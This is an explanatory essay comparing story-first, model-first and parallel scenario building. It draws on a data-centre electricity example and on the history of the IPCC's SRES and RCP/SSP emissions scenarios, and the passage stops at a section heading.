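# Stories first or models first: how AI forecasting exercises build scenarios

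## Storylines, models and the orders in which they can be built

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, in words, numbers or both. Governments, companies and research bodies write scenarios when a decision depends on developments that nobody can predict with confidence, such as how much carbon the world will emit, how much water a river basin will need, or how soon AI systems will do the work of engineers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published the best-known set in 2000. It consisted of emissions storylines that had been quantified using six models. AI forecasters now write scenarios too. One example is AI 2027, a 2025 account of very fast AI progress whose story and models were developed side by side.

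A team that wants both a narrative and calculations can write the narrative first and then calculate, calculate first and then describe the result, or do both at once. That choice affects who can contribute, which mistakes are found early and which ones become too hard to correct. Whether it makes the result more accurate is a separate question.

### The terms, on one example

Data centres' electricity use in 2030 is a convenient example, because AI accounts for most of the growth and the International Energy Agency (IEA), a public body that advises governments on energy, keeps recalculating the figure. In 2025, its *Energy demand from AI* estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) in 2024 and projected that they would use about 945 TWh in 2030.

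A *storyline* is a written account of what happens in a scenario and why. In one invented example, large firms have handed much of their office work to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, by 2028. Developers order servers faster than grids can connect them. Residents near the new sites blame them for higher electricity bills and block new power lines, and in 2030 half of the server capacity planned since 2026 has no power.

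*Drivers* are the factors that move the quantity. The IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, names three: efficiency, uptake and new uses. Energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but the number of users is climbing, and video generation and agents use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than plain text. These drivers have large, opposing effects. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If each task took a tenth of the energy it had taken a year earlier, the volume of work must have grown about fifteenfold (a rough figure, since training new models also uses power). If efficiency had improved twelvefold instead, the same growth in work would have raised consumption by only 25%.

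A *feedback* is an effect of the trajectory that in turn speeds it up or slows it down. *IPCC vocabulary* (2023), a plain-language glossary, defines a positive feedback as one that strengthens the initial change and a negative feedback as one that weakens it, so the terms don't imply approval or disapproval. Useful AI brings in revenue, revenue attracts investors, and investors pay for more data centres. Those data centres also strain the grid and annoy neighbours, which delays the next site. The IEA describes both loops in its update, which reports booming investment alongside shortages of grid connections, chips and memory.

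A *model-based projection* is a future path that somebody computes from equations and stated inputs. A very small model of the example would be

$$E = 8.76 \times C \times u$$

where *E* is electricity in TWh a year, *C* is the capacity of the world's data centres in gigawatts (GW), *u* is the share of that capacity in use on average, and 8.76 converts a gigawatt running all year into terawatt-hours. The IEA's World Energy Outlook 2026 supplies a value for *C*. According to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish news report on the Outlook, the world has 120 GW today and will add another 120 GW by the end of the decade. With *C* at 240 and *u* at 0.48 the formula gives about 1,000 TWh, the Outlook's own figure for 2030 as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The value of *u* is simply the one that makes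 the sum come out. The IEA itself works from server shipments and from satellite images of 93 large sites.

*Quantification* means turning the words of the storyline into numbers that such a model can use. If half of the new 120 GW stands without power, *C* is 180, which gives 750 TWh. But the storyline also has agents doing office work, and agents can work through the night, so a modeller might raise *u* to 0.6 and get 946 TWh. Two careful people can therefore read the same paragraph and end up almost 200 TWh apart. The higher figure almost exactly matches the IEA's 2025 projection, even though this storyline assumes blocked power lines, so a reader can't infer the storyline from the 2030 total alone.

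A *forecast* states what its author expects to happen, preferably with a probability, such as a 70% chance that consumption in 2030 falls between 800 and 1,100 TWh. The IPCC's *Glossary* describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts", and projections as conditional on assumptions that may or may not hold. Somebody who publishes 750 TWh as a projection claims only that blocked lines and unchanged usage would lead to that figure. The IEA likewise published three alternatives to its Base Case for 2035: above 1,700 TWh if adoption and supply chains do better, about 970 TWh if efficiency improves faster, and about 700 TWh if adoption disappoints and bottlenecks limit growth. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. By 2026 the IEA was judging likelihood, as a forecaster does, when it wrote that bottlenecks had made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely.

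Modellers sometimes use *scenario* more narrowly. Openmod, a wiki for energy modellers, lists the IPCC's definition and a second one, in which a dataset describes a scenario and changing any parameter creates a new scenario. Under the second definition, the 750 and 946 TWh results are two scenarios. In the broader sense, which is the useful one for comparing stories with models, they are two quantifications of a single storyline.

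### What comes first, and what it costs to change

Story-first work fixes the events and their causes before anyone calculates. A group meets, agrees on a story in which residents block the power lines, and gives it to a modeller, who must find values of *C* and *u* to fit it. Groups usually work in this order because people can contribute without reading an equation. A county official or a resident can explain what would make people block a power line, and the story can include public anger even though no term in the formula represents it. Narrative methods may also be especially useful for thinking about qualitative breaks from a trend, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US research organisation RAND.

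When a group writes the story first, it may not discover that the numbers are wrong until after it has agreed on the plot. Suppose the group had agreed that data centres would use a fifth of the world's electricity in 2030. In the IEA's 2026 projection, 950 TWh is around 3% of world demand, so a fifth would be some 6,300 TWh, or about 720 GW running continuously, which is six times the capacity that exists today. This arithmetic rules out the idea, but by then thirty people have agreed to it and the rest of the plot depends on it. Somebody must reconvene the group or quietly soften the text. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) describes related pressures on fiction about AI: writers need to entertain, extremes appeal to audiences, and nobody holds writers to account for misleading pictures of the future. Workshop participants have less need to entertain, but a dramatic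 plot probably still survives their discussion better than a dull one.

Model-first work fixes the equation and its inputs, and the prose must then describe the results. The totals add up from the start, and the modeller can rerun the calculation when the data change. The IEA's figure for 2030 went from 945 to 950 to 1,000 TWh in about a year and a half without anyone having to renegotiate the storyline. A model also makes its assumptions easier to criticize. Sarma and colleagues find this strength in models of AI progress that start from computing power.

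In this order, the model's inputs are easy to change but its structure is not. If the equation has no term for local opposition, somebody must either rebuild it or represent the opposition as a lower value of *C*. People who know a lot about opposition but nothing about the model will find it hard to object. The IEA's alternative cases are near this end of the range. Each attaches a few sentences of assumptions to a calculation, and the term "local bottlenecks" includes any political causes without specifying them.

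Parallel work begins with a short list that both teams accept, for instance the drivers, the dates and a rough range for each input. The writers and modellers then work separately and compare results at agreed points. This saves time because neither team waits for the other. Speed matters more in AI than in most fields. Sarma and colleagues note that while they were drafting their review at the end of 2025, four leading laboratories released major new models within 25 days. A two-year sequence of workshops followed by modelling would be out of date when it finished. However, the shared list becomes hard to change once both teams have built on it. The teams may also discover a mismatch late, when the finished story describes blocked power lines and the finished model assumes 240 GW of working data centres.

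Most teams can go back and revise earlier work, so these labels describe what a team commits to first rather than a strict sequence. A story-first team with time for three rounds of revision may end up with something close to a parallel exercise. With time for only one round, a team tends to keep what it committed to first.

### What "engages better" could mean

People who favour stories often argue that stories engage an audience better than models do. That claim could be about participation, the modellers, the readers or decisions, and each version needs its own evidence.

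Drafts from before and after a workshop are better evidence of participation than an attendance list, because they show whose objections changed the text. Avin considers workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools for exploring AI futures, provided they are realistic, integrative and data-driven. He also warns that group studies give a partial view if they include too few kinds of participant and become unmanageable if they include too many. These are his judgements after surveying the methods, and he does not measure what participants changed.

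One can check whether modellers used a storyline by tracing its sentences to the model's inputs. In the example, "half of the capacity stands without power" leads to a *C* of 180, but the residents' anger over their bills leads to no input and so does not affect the calculation. A stricter test would be to give the storyline to several modelling teams, withhold it from others, and compare the inputs they choose.

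Readers' understanding of a scenario and their trust in it need separate tests. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the story, the numbers or both, then ask them what the scenario claims and how far they believe it. A reader who mistakes the 750 TWh figure for a prediction trusts the scenario more but understands it less. Asking people whether the exercise helped them is a poor substitute for these tests, because people can misjudge what helps them. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had worked 20% faster.

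Changed decisions are the hardest effect to establish, because one needs to know what an electricity company would have built without the scenario. Its plans from before and after would help, and so would the plans of a similar company that never saw the scenario. Sarma and colleagues mention wargames held in 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of advanced AI and the warning time they assumed. Recommendations in a game commit nobody to anything, so this doesn't show that a decision changed. Sarma and colleagues also argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance tells them little about whether they could change that chance. They propose asking conditional questions, such as how consumption in 2030 would change if regulators approved grid connections faster. A scenario can answer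 such a question if it is built around a choice that the user controls.

Accuracy is a fifth question, separate from the other four. An exercise can have a full workshop, loyal modellers, trusting readers and an effect on a budget, and still get its numbers wrong. A company may also profit from having planned for blocked power lines even if the blockage never happens. Judging accuracy requires a dated forecast and an outcome to compare it with. The IEA's figure for 2030 will be tested this way in time. Data-centre consumption grew 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's projections, but one year is only a small test. Forecasts can also change what they predict, as Sarma and colleagues point out with Moore's Law, an observation about the pace of chip improvement that the industry turned into a target. If grid operators build for 1,000 TWh because the IEA projected it, they remove one of the obstacles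 to reaching it.

### Scenarios among the other ways of forecasting AI

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot yet be checked against an outcome. Sarma and colleagues, who use the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, stress that nobody has a track record in predicting it. They cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. Their review is a useful overview of the field, but it does not claim to be a systematic review, and language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised.

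The map has four main methods, and the data-centre example shows how they differ. *Expert surveys* would ask energy researchers for a number. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date from the previous year's survey. When the question was about the full automation of labour, the median answer was 2116. The 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that many respondents have no settled date in mind. Avin's recommendation to treat surveys as data on what people currently believe seems right.

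*Prediction markets* and forecasting platforms pool many people's guesses and reward the accurate ones. On Metaculus, one of the largest platforms, the median forecast date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Its forecasters have a good record on short, well-specified questions. But the platform must define AGI narrowly enough for someone to judge whether it has been achieved, and a narrower definition will be met sooner.

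*Trend extrapolation* extends a measured trend into the future, so it cannot anticipate a break in that trend. Data-centre electricity consumption grew 12% a year over the five years to 2024, and continuing at that rate from 2024's 415 TWh gives about 820 TWh in 2030. Using 2025's consumption of 485 TWh and that year's growth of 17% gives more than 1,060 TWh. The most watched trend in AI is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs for it. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end.

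*Compute-based models* estimate how much computing power AGI would need, often by analogy with the brain, and when developers could afford it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model put the median date around 2050, and two years later she moved her own median to about 2040. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. These are fully model-based projections, and Sarma and colleagues find that modest changes to the biological estimates shift the date by decades.

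Scenarios can take inputs from all of these, such as a date from a survey or a growth rate from a trend, and they add a sequence of events that connects them. Supporters value the sequence because a critic has to name the step that seems implausible. Sceptics reply that a story can be implausible even if each step is plausible. The arithmetic supports them if readers take the story as a forecast, since ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have a 35% chance of all occurring.

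Sarma and colleagues would have planners use even the forecasts as scenarios, as defence ministries do when they prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. This works for deciding which plans to have ready, but less well when a utility can afford only one new power line and each of its three scenarios calls for a different one, because that choice depends on how likely each scenario is.

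## The IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000: storylines quantified by six models

Climate modellers need estimates of future greenhouse gas emissions, and the IPCC published sets of scenarios for this purpose in 1990, 1992 and 2000. The 2000 set, in the Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES), is the standard example of story-first work. A writing team agreed on four storylines, and six modelling groups then turned them into 40 scenarios. But the storylines contained numbers from older projections before the six models ran, and most later revisions were to the numbers.

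### Why the IPCC replaced its 1992 scenarios

The 1992 set, IS92, had six scenarios, labelled a to f, and was the first global set to cover the full range of greenhouse gases. According to *Scenarios* (2022), a history of the IPCC's scenario work, a single American model produced all six.

The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, a 2007 evaluation that draws heavily on minutes of the SRES team's meetings, traces the new exercise to two criticisms of IS92. Alcamo and colleagues, who reviewed the set for the IPCC in 1995, found it inconsistent with other published scenarios for major regions. The set also missed the collapse of the Soviet Union and the spread of limits on sulphur emissions. They objected to the reliance on one model, and to scenarios that were useful only as inputs to climate models. Parikh had complained in 1992 that IS92a widened the gap in emissions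 per person between rich and poor countries, which favoured the countries that were already rich. Most users added to the problem by taking IS92a alone and calling it "business as usual", although the IPCC had recommended using the whole range.

In 1996, the IPCC's plenary session asked for a new set of scenarios that would draw on the existing literature, use more than one model, be open to any group with relevant expertise, and assume no new climate policy. Participants also had an unwritten understanding that incomes in the North and South should converge. Part of every storyline was therefore fixed before anyone started writing. *The evolution of the IPCC's emissions scenarios* (Girod, Wiek and colleagues, 2009) found that titles, classification, assumptions and methods all changed across the three sets, so comparing IS92 with SRES can't isolate the effect of writing storylines.

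### From a workshop in Paris to 40 scenarios

The writing team started in January 1997 and collected more than 400 published scenarios in a database. Most covered only carbon dioxide from energy, and many lacked documentation or left it unclear whether they assumed efforts to cut emissions. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program concluded that the team had to develop its own scenarios largely independently of this collection. Earlier model runs still constrained the storylines, because the IPCC designed the new scenarios to keep population, economic growth and energy use within the published range.

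At a workshop in Paris in April 1997, participants chose two uncertainties to tell the storylines apart. One was whether the world would mainly value economic prosperity (A) or balance it with ecological concerns (B). The other was whether economies and institutions would keep integrating globally (1) or fragment into regions (2). By July 1998, the four combinations had these figures for 2100:

| Storyline | Orientation | Population (billion) | GDP (trillion 1990 US$) | Final energy (exajoules) | Model |
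|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | economic, global | 7.1 | 530 | about 1,700 | AIM (Japan) |
| A2 | economic, regional | 15.1 | 250 | 870 | ASF (US) |
| B1 | environmental, global | 7.1 | 340 | 770 | IMAGE (Netherlands) |
| B2 | environmental, regional | 10.4 | 235 | 950 | MESSAGE (Austria) |

Final energy is the energy delivered to users, such as petrol and electricity, and an exajoule is about 278 TWh.

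The IPCC wrote in the finished report that there had been "considerable resistance" within the team to such a simple classification, and that it presented the two axes for illustration only. The axes had probably helped a large group settle on four storylines, then seemed too crude once those storylines had developed. The team also excluded catastrophes, although the literature contained many, with titles such as "Barbarization" and "New World Disorder". It reasoned that emissions might be low in a collapsing world but nobody would give them much attention. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's evaluators thought the set was too optimistic for planning, since poor regions catch up to some degree in every scenario.

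The IPCC's *SRES Approach and Process* describes the storylines as "essentially complete" by January 1998, when the modelling groups began to quantify them. The minutes suggest that the two stages overlapped by a few months, because the team had already asked modellers in autumn 1997 for initial results within 10% of specified values for 2100. Each storyline had targets for world population and GDP, which came from sources such as the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), the Austrian institute that runs MESSAGE, according to the IPCC's data centre. Population projections are themselves calculated from assumed birth and death rates. So the storylines came before the six models' runs but were never independent of models, and representatives of all six modelling groups sat on the team that wrote them.

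Accounts differ more sharply on what happened next. The IPCC reported that the team revised the storylines and scenarios together for two years. In *Learning from global emissions scenarios*, O'Neill and Nakicenovic (2008) called the process, which Nakicenovic had led, "highly iterative". The U.S. Climate Change Science Program found that the storylines got little attention once modelling had begun, partly for lack of time and partly because modellers dominated the team. Its account is more convincing because it includes a test case. In 1998, while the work was still under way, the United Nations published new population projections with substantially lower fertility. The team did not adopt them, and its targets hardly changed.

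A1 is the clearest case of modelling changing the content of a storyline. It originally had a balanced mix of fossil and non-fossil energy. Modelling teams then tried versions dominated by coal, by oil and gas, or by non-fossil technology, and these became separate groups within A1. When governments approved the report's summary in March 2000, they merged the two fossil-heavy groups into one, A1FI, at the request of the Saudi delegation.

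Climate modellers could not wait for that approval, so the IPCC released drafts to them in 1998. Later scenario builders dealt with the same delay by starting from the climate models' inputs. For the 1998 drafts, the team chose one model run to represent each storyline and called it a *marker*. It considered which run fitted the story best, what the modelling teams preferred and how wide a range of emissions the markers would cover. It also wanted the four markers to come from four different models. That shared out the work, but it means the gap between the A1 and A2 markers partly reflects the difference between a Japanese and an American model. The report has four markers, though later accounts often mention six. Its summary adds one illustrative scenario each for A1FI and A1T, the non-fossil version of A1.

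### The A1 storyline in numbers

A1 describes very rapid economic growth, low population growth and the quick spread of efficient technologies. In the workshop's sketch, every developing country grows as Japan and Korea did between the 1950s and the 1980s, and world population peaks at 9 billion by 2050. "Low population growth" became 7.1 billion people in 2100, and "very rapid economic growth" became a world economy of $530 trillion, or about $75,000 a person, compared with under $17,000 in A2. A1's "increased cultural and social interactions" were not quantified. The IPCC acknowledged that many such features do not drive emissions directly, but argued that including them kept the scenarios from being arbitrary combinations of parameters.

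The storyline did not determine emissions. In the team's figures of July 1998, the balanced version of A1 emitted about 15 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100 and a fossil-heavy version about 30 billion. Population, income and final energy were much the same in both, so the fossil-heavy version released about twice as much carbon per unit of energy. The choice of energy technology within A1 changed emissions almost as much as all the differences in population and economic growth across the whole set of scenarios. B2 also emitted about 15 billion tonnes, with 10.4 billion people and an average income of about $23,000. Perhaps the best argument for having written the storylines is that somebody studying who would suffer from a given amount of warming needs to know which of these worlds it happens in.

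Before the markers existed, the six models produced substantially different results for the same storyline, especially at the regional level. The team then asked the other groups to reproduce each marker's population, GDP and final energy. Population was an input to all six models, but some calculated GDP or final energy as an output, so the modellers had to adjust other settings until the output matched the marker's. Agreement between the models after this point is therefore weak evidence that the storyline implies those numbers.

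Even so, many runs did not fully match their marker. The IPCC's *Scenarios*, a section of the SRES report, lists which runs stayed within agreed limits of it. Worldwide, these were 5% for population, 10% for GDP and 15% for final energy. All six models ran the balanced A1 story, and the five that had not produced the marker matched its population and, with a few exceptions, its GDP. Only MESSAGE also matched its final energy, while the other four differed from it by more than 15%. Of the 40 scenarios, 26 matched their marker's global population and GDP, and only 11 matched it on all three quantities in every region.

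The most publicized criticism of SRES concerned how it measured income. All but one of the models compared countries' GDP at market exchange rates, which make poor countries look poorer than they are because prices there are lower. Castles and Henderson argued in 2003 that this exaggerated the growth needed to catch up, and with it future emissions. The reply was that market rates also exaggerate how far energy use per dollar must fall, which roughly cancels the first error. Suppose a country uses a quarter as much energy per person as a rich one, and its income is a tenth of the rich country's at market rates but a quarter at local prices. At market rates, its income must grow tenfold to catch up while its energy use per dollar falls by 60%. At local prices, its income grows fourfold and its energy use per dollar stays the same. Energy use quadruples either way. The U.S. Climate Change Science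 Program accepted this reply, so the criticism undermines the income projections much more than the emissions projections.

### Who took part, and what the storylines did for them

A 1994 IPCC review recommended broad participation, particularly by researchers from developing countries. The writing team eventually had more than 50 members from 18 countries, including, according to the IPCC, some with backgrounds in non-governmental organizations. All six modelling groups that volunteered were based in Europe, North America or Japan, although their staff and the writing team were more international.

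The *open process*, a website where anyone could comment, ran from June 1998 to January 1999. By then the storylines had been essentially complete for five months. The website invited new scenarios and general suggestions, preferably based on referenced literature, so a farmer or a city official would have had little to submit. The IPCC reported that the comments led to refinements of the markers but not to changes in population, GDP or the order of magnitude of emissions. The process consulted researchers about numbers, so it offers no evidence on whether storylines draw in people who cannot read a model.

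Even climate modellers, the main users, took no part in developing the scenarios. At a briefing in September 1997, the team learned that the modellers wanted scenarios early, with separate figures for each major gas and regional detail for sulphur, ideally split by chimney height. The emissions models could not produce most of that detail. In June 1998, the climate modellers asked for a central, a high and a stabilization case. The team gave them the four markers, refused to call any of them central and recommended using all four. Most later climate modelling used only A2 and B2, sometimes with A1B, the balanced version of A1.

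The IPCC's *Narrative Storylines and Scenario Quantifications* says the storylines were meant to help the team think coherently about how the drivers interact, make the scenarios easier to explain, and guide the extra assumptions that researchers on climate impacts or policy would need. These are reasons for choosing the method, given by people who had just used it. O'Neill and Nakicenovic later judged that emissions scenario exercises had "likely" brought substantial benefits to the modelling teams, but that learning from each set as a whole had been more limited. Most of the exercises they assessed had no storylines, so the benefit may come from comparing models rather than from reading stories. Nine modelling teams went on to use SRES scenarios as baselines for 76 scenarios of stabilized greenhouse gas concentrations, so modellers valued the set, though it is unclear which part.

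The minutes contain better evidence on the storylines themselves, and most of it is unfavourable. Participants raised concerns that the texts specified little beyond what the emissions calculations required, that A1 was far more developed than the rest, and that nobody could say clearly how A2 differed from B2. The team repeatedly considered merging those two. When it tried to name the storylines, suggestions for B2 included "Small Is Beautiful", "Dynamics as Usual" and "Muddling Through", which do not seem to describe the same world. The IPCC's published report says it used plain labels because no short title captured such a complex mix of characteristics. The evaluators say it was because participants disagreed about what some of the scenarios meant, which fits the suggested names better.

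### The dispute over probabilities

The team decided at the outset not to say how likely any scenario was, because it considered the future inherently unpredictable and expected informed people to disagree about which storyline was more plausible. It chose four storylines partly because an even number has no middle one for users to single out, as they had done with IS92a.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider and several other researchers sharply criticized this decision. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's summary, the critics saw no technical obstacle to putting probabilities on ranges of emissions. They argued that the team must have judged likelihood anyway when it accepted some model results and rejected others, so it withheld information by not giving probabilities. They also argued that if the experts declined to give odds, less informed people would supply them.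 Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* cites Schneider for the further point that decision theory requires probabilities for weighing costs against benefits.

Grübler and Nakicenovic, both SRES authors, replied in 2001 that the drivers depend on one another, so assigning probabilities would require a joint distribution over all of them. Ten drivers with three possible states each already give 59,049 combinations, and nobody has evidence about most of them. They argued that any probabilities would be spurious and arbitrary.

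As critics had predicted, other researchers soon derived probabilities from SRES. Some treated every level of emissions between the markers as equally likely, and others counted how many scenarios fell into each interval. Counting gives the kind of misleading result the SRES team had feared. A1 accounts for 17 of the 40 scenarios and A2 for six, so a count makes an A1 world almost three times as likely as an A2 world. But A1 has more scenarios because modellers explored variations in energy technology mainly within that storyline, and the team limited such variations in the others to keep the total down.

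The evaluators thought the two sides were discussing different things. It may be pointless to ask how likely "an A1 world" is, with its institutions and culture, but it is reasonable to ask how likely emissions are to exceed 20 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100, and many users treated SRES as a set of emissions curves. The evaluators seem right, which leaves the team with the weaker case on the question most users had. Even if experts disagreed, the team could have asked each member for odds on the emissions range and published the spread. Its caution is easier to defend for the storylines. Critics of scenario methods argue that readers overestimate how likely a detailed story is, and attaching a percentage to the story could make that worse.

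### Cross-impact balance: a test of consistency

SRES presented its storylines as internally consistent and equally possible. The team had judged consistency by discussion. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (2012), Schweizer and Kriegler checked it with *cross-impact balance*, a method Weimer-Jehle had published in 2006. An analyst lists the factors in a storyline and the states each can take. For every pair of factors, experts judge how strongly each state of one promotes or hinders each state of the other, and the analyst adds up the judgements. A scenario is consistent if, for each factor, the combined influence of all the others favours the state that the scenario assigns to it.

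An invented example with three factors shows the arithmetic. Economic growth is high or low, environmental policy is strict or lax, and energy is clean or fossil. Nothing in the example influences growth, so both of its states always pass. The experts' judgements are:

| If the scenario has | Push on policy | Push on energy |
|---|---|---|
| high growth | 1 towards strict | 2 towards fossil |
| low growth | 1 towards lax | none |
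| strict policy | – | 1 towards clean |
| lax policy | – | 1 towards fossil |
| clean energy | 2 towards strict | – |
| fossil energy | 2 towards lax | – |

Suppose a scenario combines high growth, lax policy and fossil energy. Energy gets a push of 2 + 1 = 3 towards fossil. Policy gets a push of 1 towards strict and 2 towards lax, which leaves a net push of 1 towards lax. Both results match what the scenario assumes, so it is consistent.

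Another scenario combines high growth, strict policy and clean energy. Policy passes, with 1 + 2 = 3 towards strict. Energy fails because it gets 2 towards fossil from growth and only 1 towards clean from policy. Energy would therefore turn fossil and then push policy towards lax, which would lead to the first scenario. That scenario is one of three consistent combinations out of the eight possible. The other two are low growth with lax policy and fossil energy, and low growth with strict policy and clean energy.

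Another expert might think that policy has a much stronger effect on energy and score it 3 instead of 1. Clean energy would then have the higher score in the rich, strict world, 3 to 2, and that scenario would become consistent too. The fossil scenario is consistent under either judgement.

The SRES scenarios varied in consistency, and Schweizer concluded that they were not equally plausible descriptions of long-term trends. Highly carbon-intensive futures were perfectly consistent, including some whose emissions might exceed anything in SRES, and they stayed consistent when she changed individual judgements. The A1T scenarios, with the lowest carbon dioxide emissions, became substantially more consistent when she strengthened the influence of global environmental policy on the energy system. Schweizer and Kriegler concluded that SRES contained too few carbon-intensive storylines. A computer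 can score every combination, including the many that workshop participants would not think to discuss.

The finding about A1T partly reflects the IPCC's instructions. The team had to leave out new climate policies, so it could not openly use the factor most likely to make a rich, low-carbon world consistent. A low score also doesn't make a future impossible. Schweizer read the inconsistent scenarios as unstable or transitional, and the world could well be in transition in 2100. The test measures consistency, not probability, so it can't settle the earlier dispute, although Schweizer hoped it would be a first step towards assigning probabilities.

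In *Telling better stories*, a response to the test, Kemp-Benedict (2012) concluded that the method should be useful for constructing the next round of climate scenarios. He did not defend the SRES storylines against the test. The method still depends on experts' judgements, as the original storylines did, and different experts could fill in the table differently. But a critic who doubts the result can change the number that seems wrong and see whether the storyline still holds, which isn't possible with the minutes of a workshop.

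## The IPCC's later scenarios: model inputs first, storylines in parallel

For the next round of climate scenarios, researchers first picked four paths for the warming effect of greenhouse gases from published model runs. They gave these to climate modellers and developed five new storylines alongside the climate work. This let climate modellers start years before the storylines were quantified. But the whole exercise took much longer than SRES, and it moved the work from an IPCC writing team to a small community of modellers.

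### Why the IPCC gave up the sequence

Emissions scenarios come from *integrated assessment models* (IAMs), which combine simplified models of the economy, energy system, land use and climate. Climate modellers use the emissions to calculate warming in detail, and impact researchers then study how the warming affects harvests, coasts or health. Under SRES, each group waited for the one before it. In November 2003, the IPCC decided to review the criticism of SRES rather than prepare new scenarios for its fourth assessment, according to the IPCC's *Expert Meeting on Emission Scenarios* (2005). The fourth assessment, published in 2007, therefore still relied on storylines from early 1998.

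In April 2006, the IPCC handed the development of scenarios to researchers and limited its own role to encouraging them. More than 130 people met at Noordwijkerhout in the Netherlands in September 2007 to plan the work. Moss, Babiker and colleagues described the plan in the IPCC's *Towards New Scenarios for Analysis of Emissions, Climate Change, Impacts* (2008). They objected that the old sequence took so many years that a scenario's population and income figures were out of date long before the impact studies using them were finished. Each change to those figures also meant running the climate models again, although the new results seldom differed detectably from the old ones. And a dispute about economics, such as the one over exchange rates in SRES, could discredit the climate simulations even though it had no bearing on their physics.

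The remedy was possible because climate models need data on gases, particles and land cover, but not the reasons people produced the emissions or cleared the land. SRES had already shown that very different societies can have similar emissions. Climate modellers could therefore start from a few concentration paths while other researchers worked out which societies might produce them. The two tasks are not fully separate, because sulphur, soot and land use affect regional climates and depend heavily on the type of society. Moss and colleagues did not settle how much this would limit the method.

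### Four pathways from published runs

The planners called the paths *representative concentration pathways* (RCPs). They labelled each one by its radiative forcing, the net extra energy that the Earth retains because of human activity, in watts per square metre (W/m²). To convert a forcing *F* into the concentration of carbon dioxide that would have the same effect, in parts per million, they used

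$$C = 278 \times e^{F/5.325}$$

where 278 is roughly the pre-industrial concentration. With *F* at 4.5, *C* is about 650.

| Pathway | Forcing (W/m²) | CO₂ equivalent (ppm) | Shape | Source model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | above 8.5 in 2100 | above 1,370 | still rising | MESSAGE (Austria) |
| RCP6 | about 6 after 2100 | about 850 | levels off | AIM (Japan) |
| RCP4.5 | about 4.5 after 2100 | about 650 | levels off | MiniCAM (US) |
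| RCP3-PD, later RCP2.6 | peaks at about 3 | peaks at about 490 | peaks, then declines | IMAGE (Netherlands) |

The selection depended largely on which scenarios were available. According to the full IPCC meeting report, more than 300 scenarios had been published after SRES, but only 32 gave total forcing in a comparable form. Integrated assessment modellers found 20 candidates that had passed peer review, included all the gases and land-use data that climate models needed, and fitted one of the four shapes. The teams also had to deliver final data by autumn 2008, and not all were willing to take part. All four models in the table had already produced scenarios for SRES.

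Each run still rested on assumptions about society. RCP8.5 came from an updated version of SRES's A2, which the planners chose partly so that climate modellers could compare their results with earlier assessments. Impact researchers had also asked for a case with strong warming, fast population growth and low economic development. But the social assumptions are not consistent across the four runs. Comparing RCP8.5 with RCP4.5 shows how different levels of forcing affect the climate, but not what climate policy would cost, because the population, the economy and the model also differ.

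Climate modellers could do full runs for only two to four pathways. For other scenarios, researchers planned to use *pattern scaling*, which scales the results of an existing run up or down. For example, if a full run projects 4 °C of warming globally and 6 °C in one region, and a simple model projects 3 °C globally for a new scenario, the regional estimate is 6 × 3/4 = 4.5 °C. Moss and colleagues expected this to work better for average temperature than for rainfall or extreme events. They doubted that it could capture thresholds, such as the point at which Greenland's ice sheet starts to shrink overall.

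### Was the parallel process faster?

The 2008 timetable allowed 12 months for the RCPs, then 24 months in which the climate runs, new emissions scenarios and storylines would proceed side by side. One after the other, the storylines and climate runs would have taken 48 months. The new order thus promised to save about a year, or up to two if a sequence would also have needed time to prepare data for the climate models. The 2022 history of the IPCC's scenarios gives the periods in which the work actually took place:

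| Step | Planned completion | Actual period |
|---|---|---|
| RCPs | autumn 2008 | 2005–2010 |
| Storylines and their numbers | autumn 2010 | 2010–2016 |
| Storylines combined with climate results | spring 2012 | from 2016 |

The storylines should have been finished by the start of November 2010, but a notice from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) lists a meeting on 1–3 November to agree on a strategy for developing them.

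Climate modellers waited at least as long for their inputs as they had under SRES, whose team released drafts in 1998, two years after the IPCC asked for scenarios. But they did not have to wait for the storylines, so the fifth assessment, in 2013 and 2014, could include projections from the RCPs before the storylines were finished.

Anyone who needed society and climate described together waited longer than they had for SRES. SRES took four years from request to approval, while the new set took ten, from the handover in 2006 to 2016. The new set was more ambitious, so the order of work can't explain the whole delay, but the storyline writers were probably under less pressure once climate modellers could start without them. Impact researchers were also still the last to get new results, and most of the impact studies in the sixth assessment, in 2022, used climate runs from the previous generation.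 Moss and colleagues had warned that the approach was untested and that a full synthesis was more likely in 2014 or later than in 2013.

### How a storyline becomes numbers: the case of SSP3

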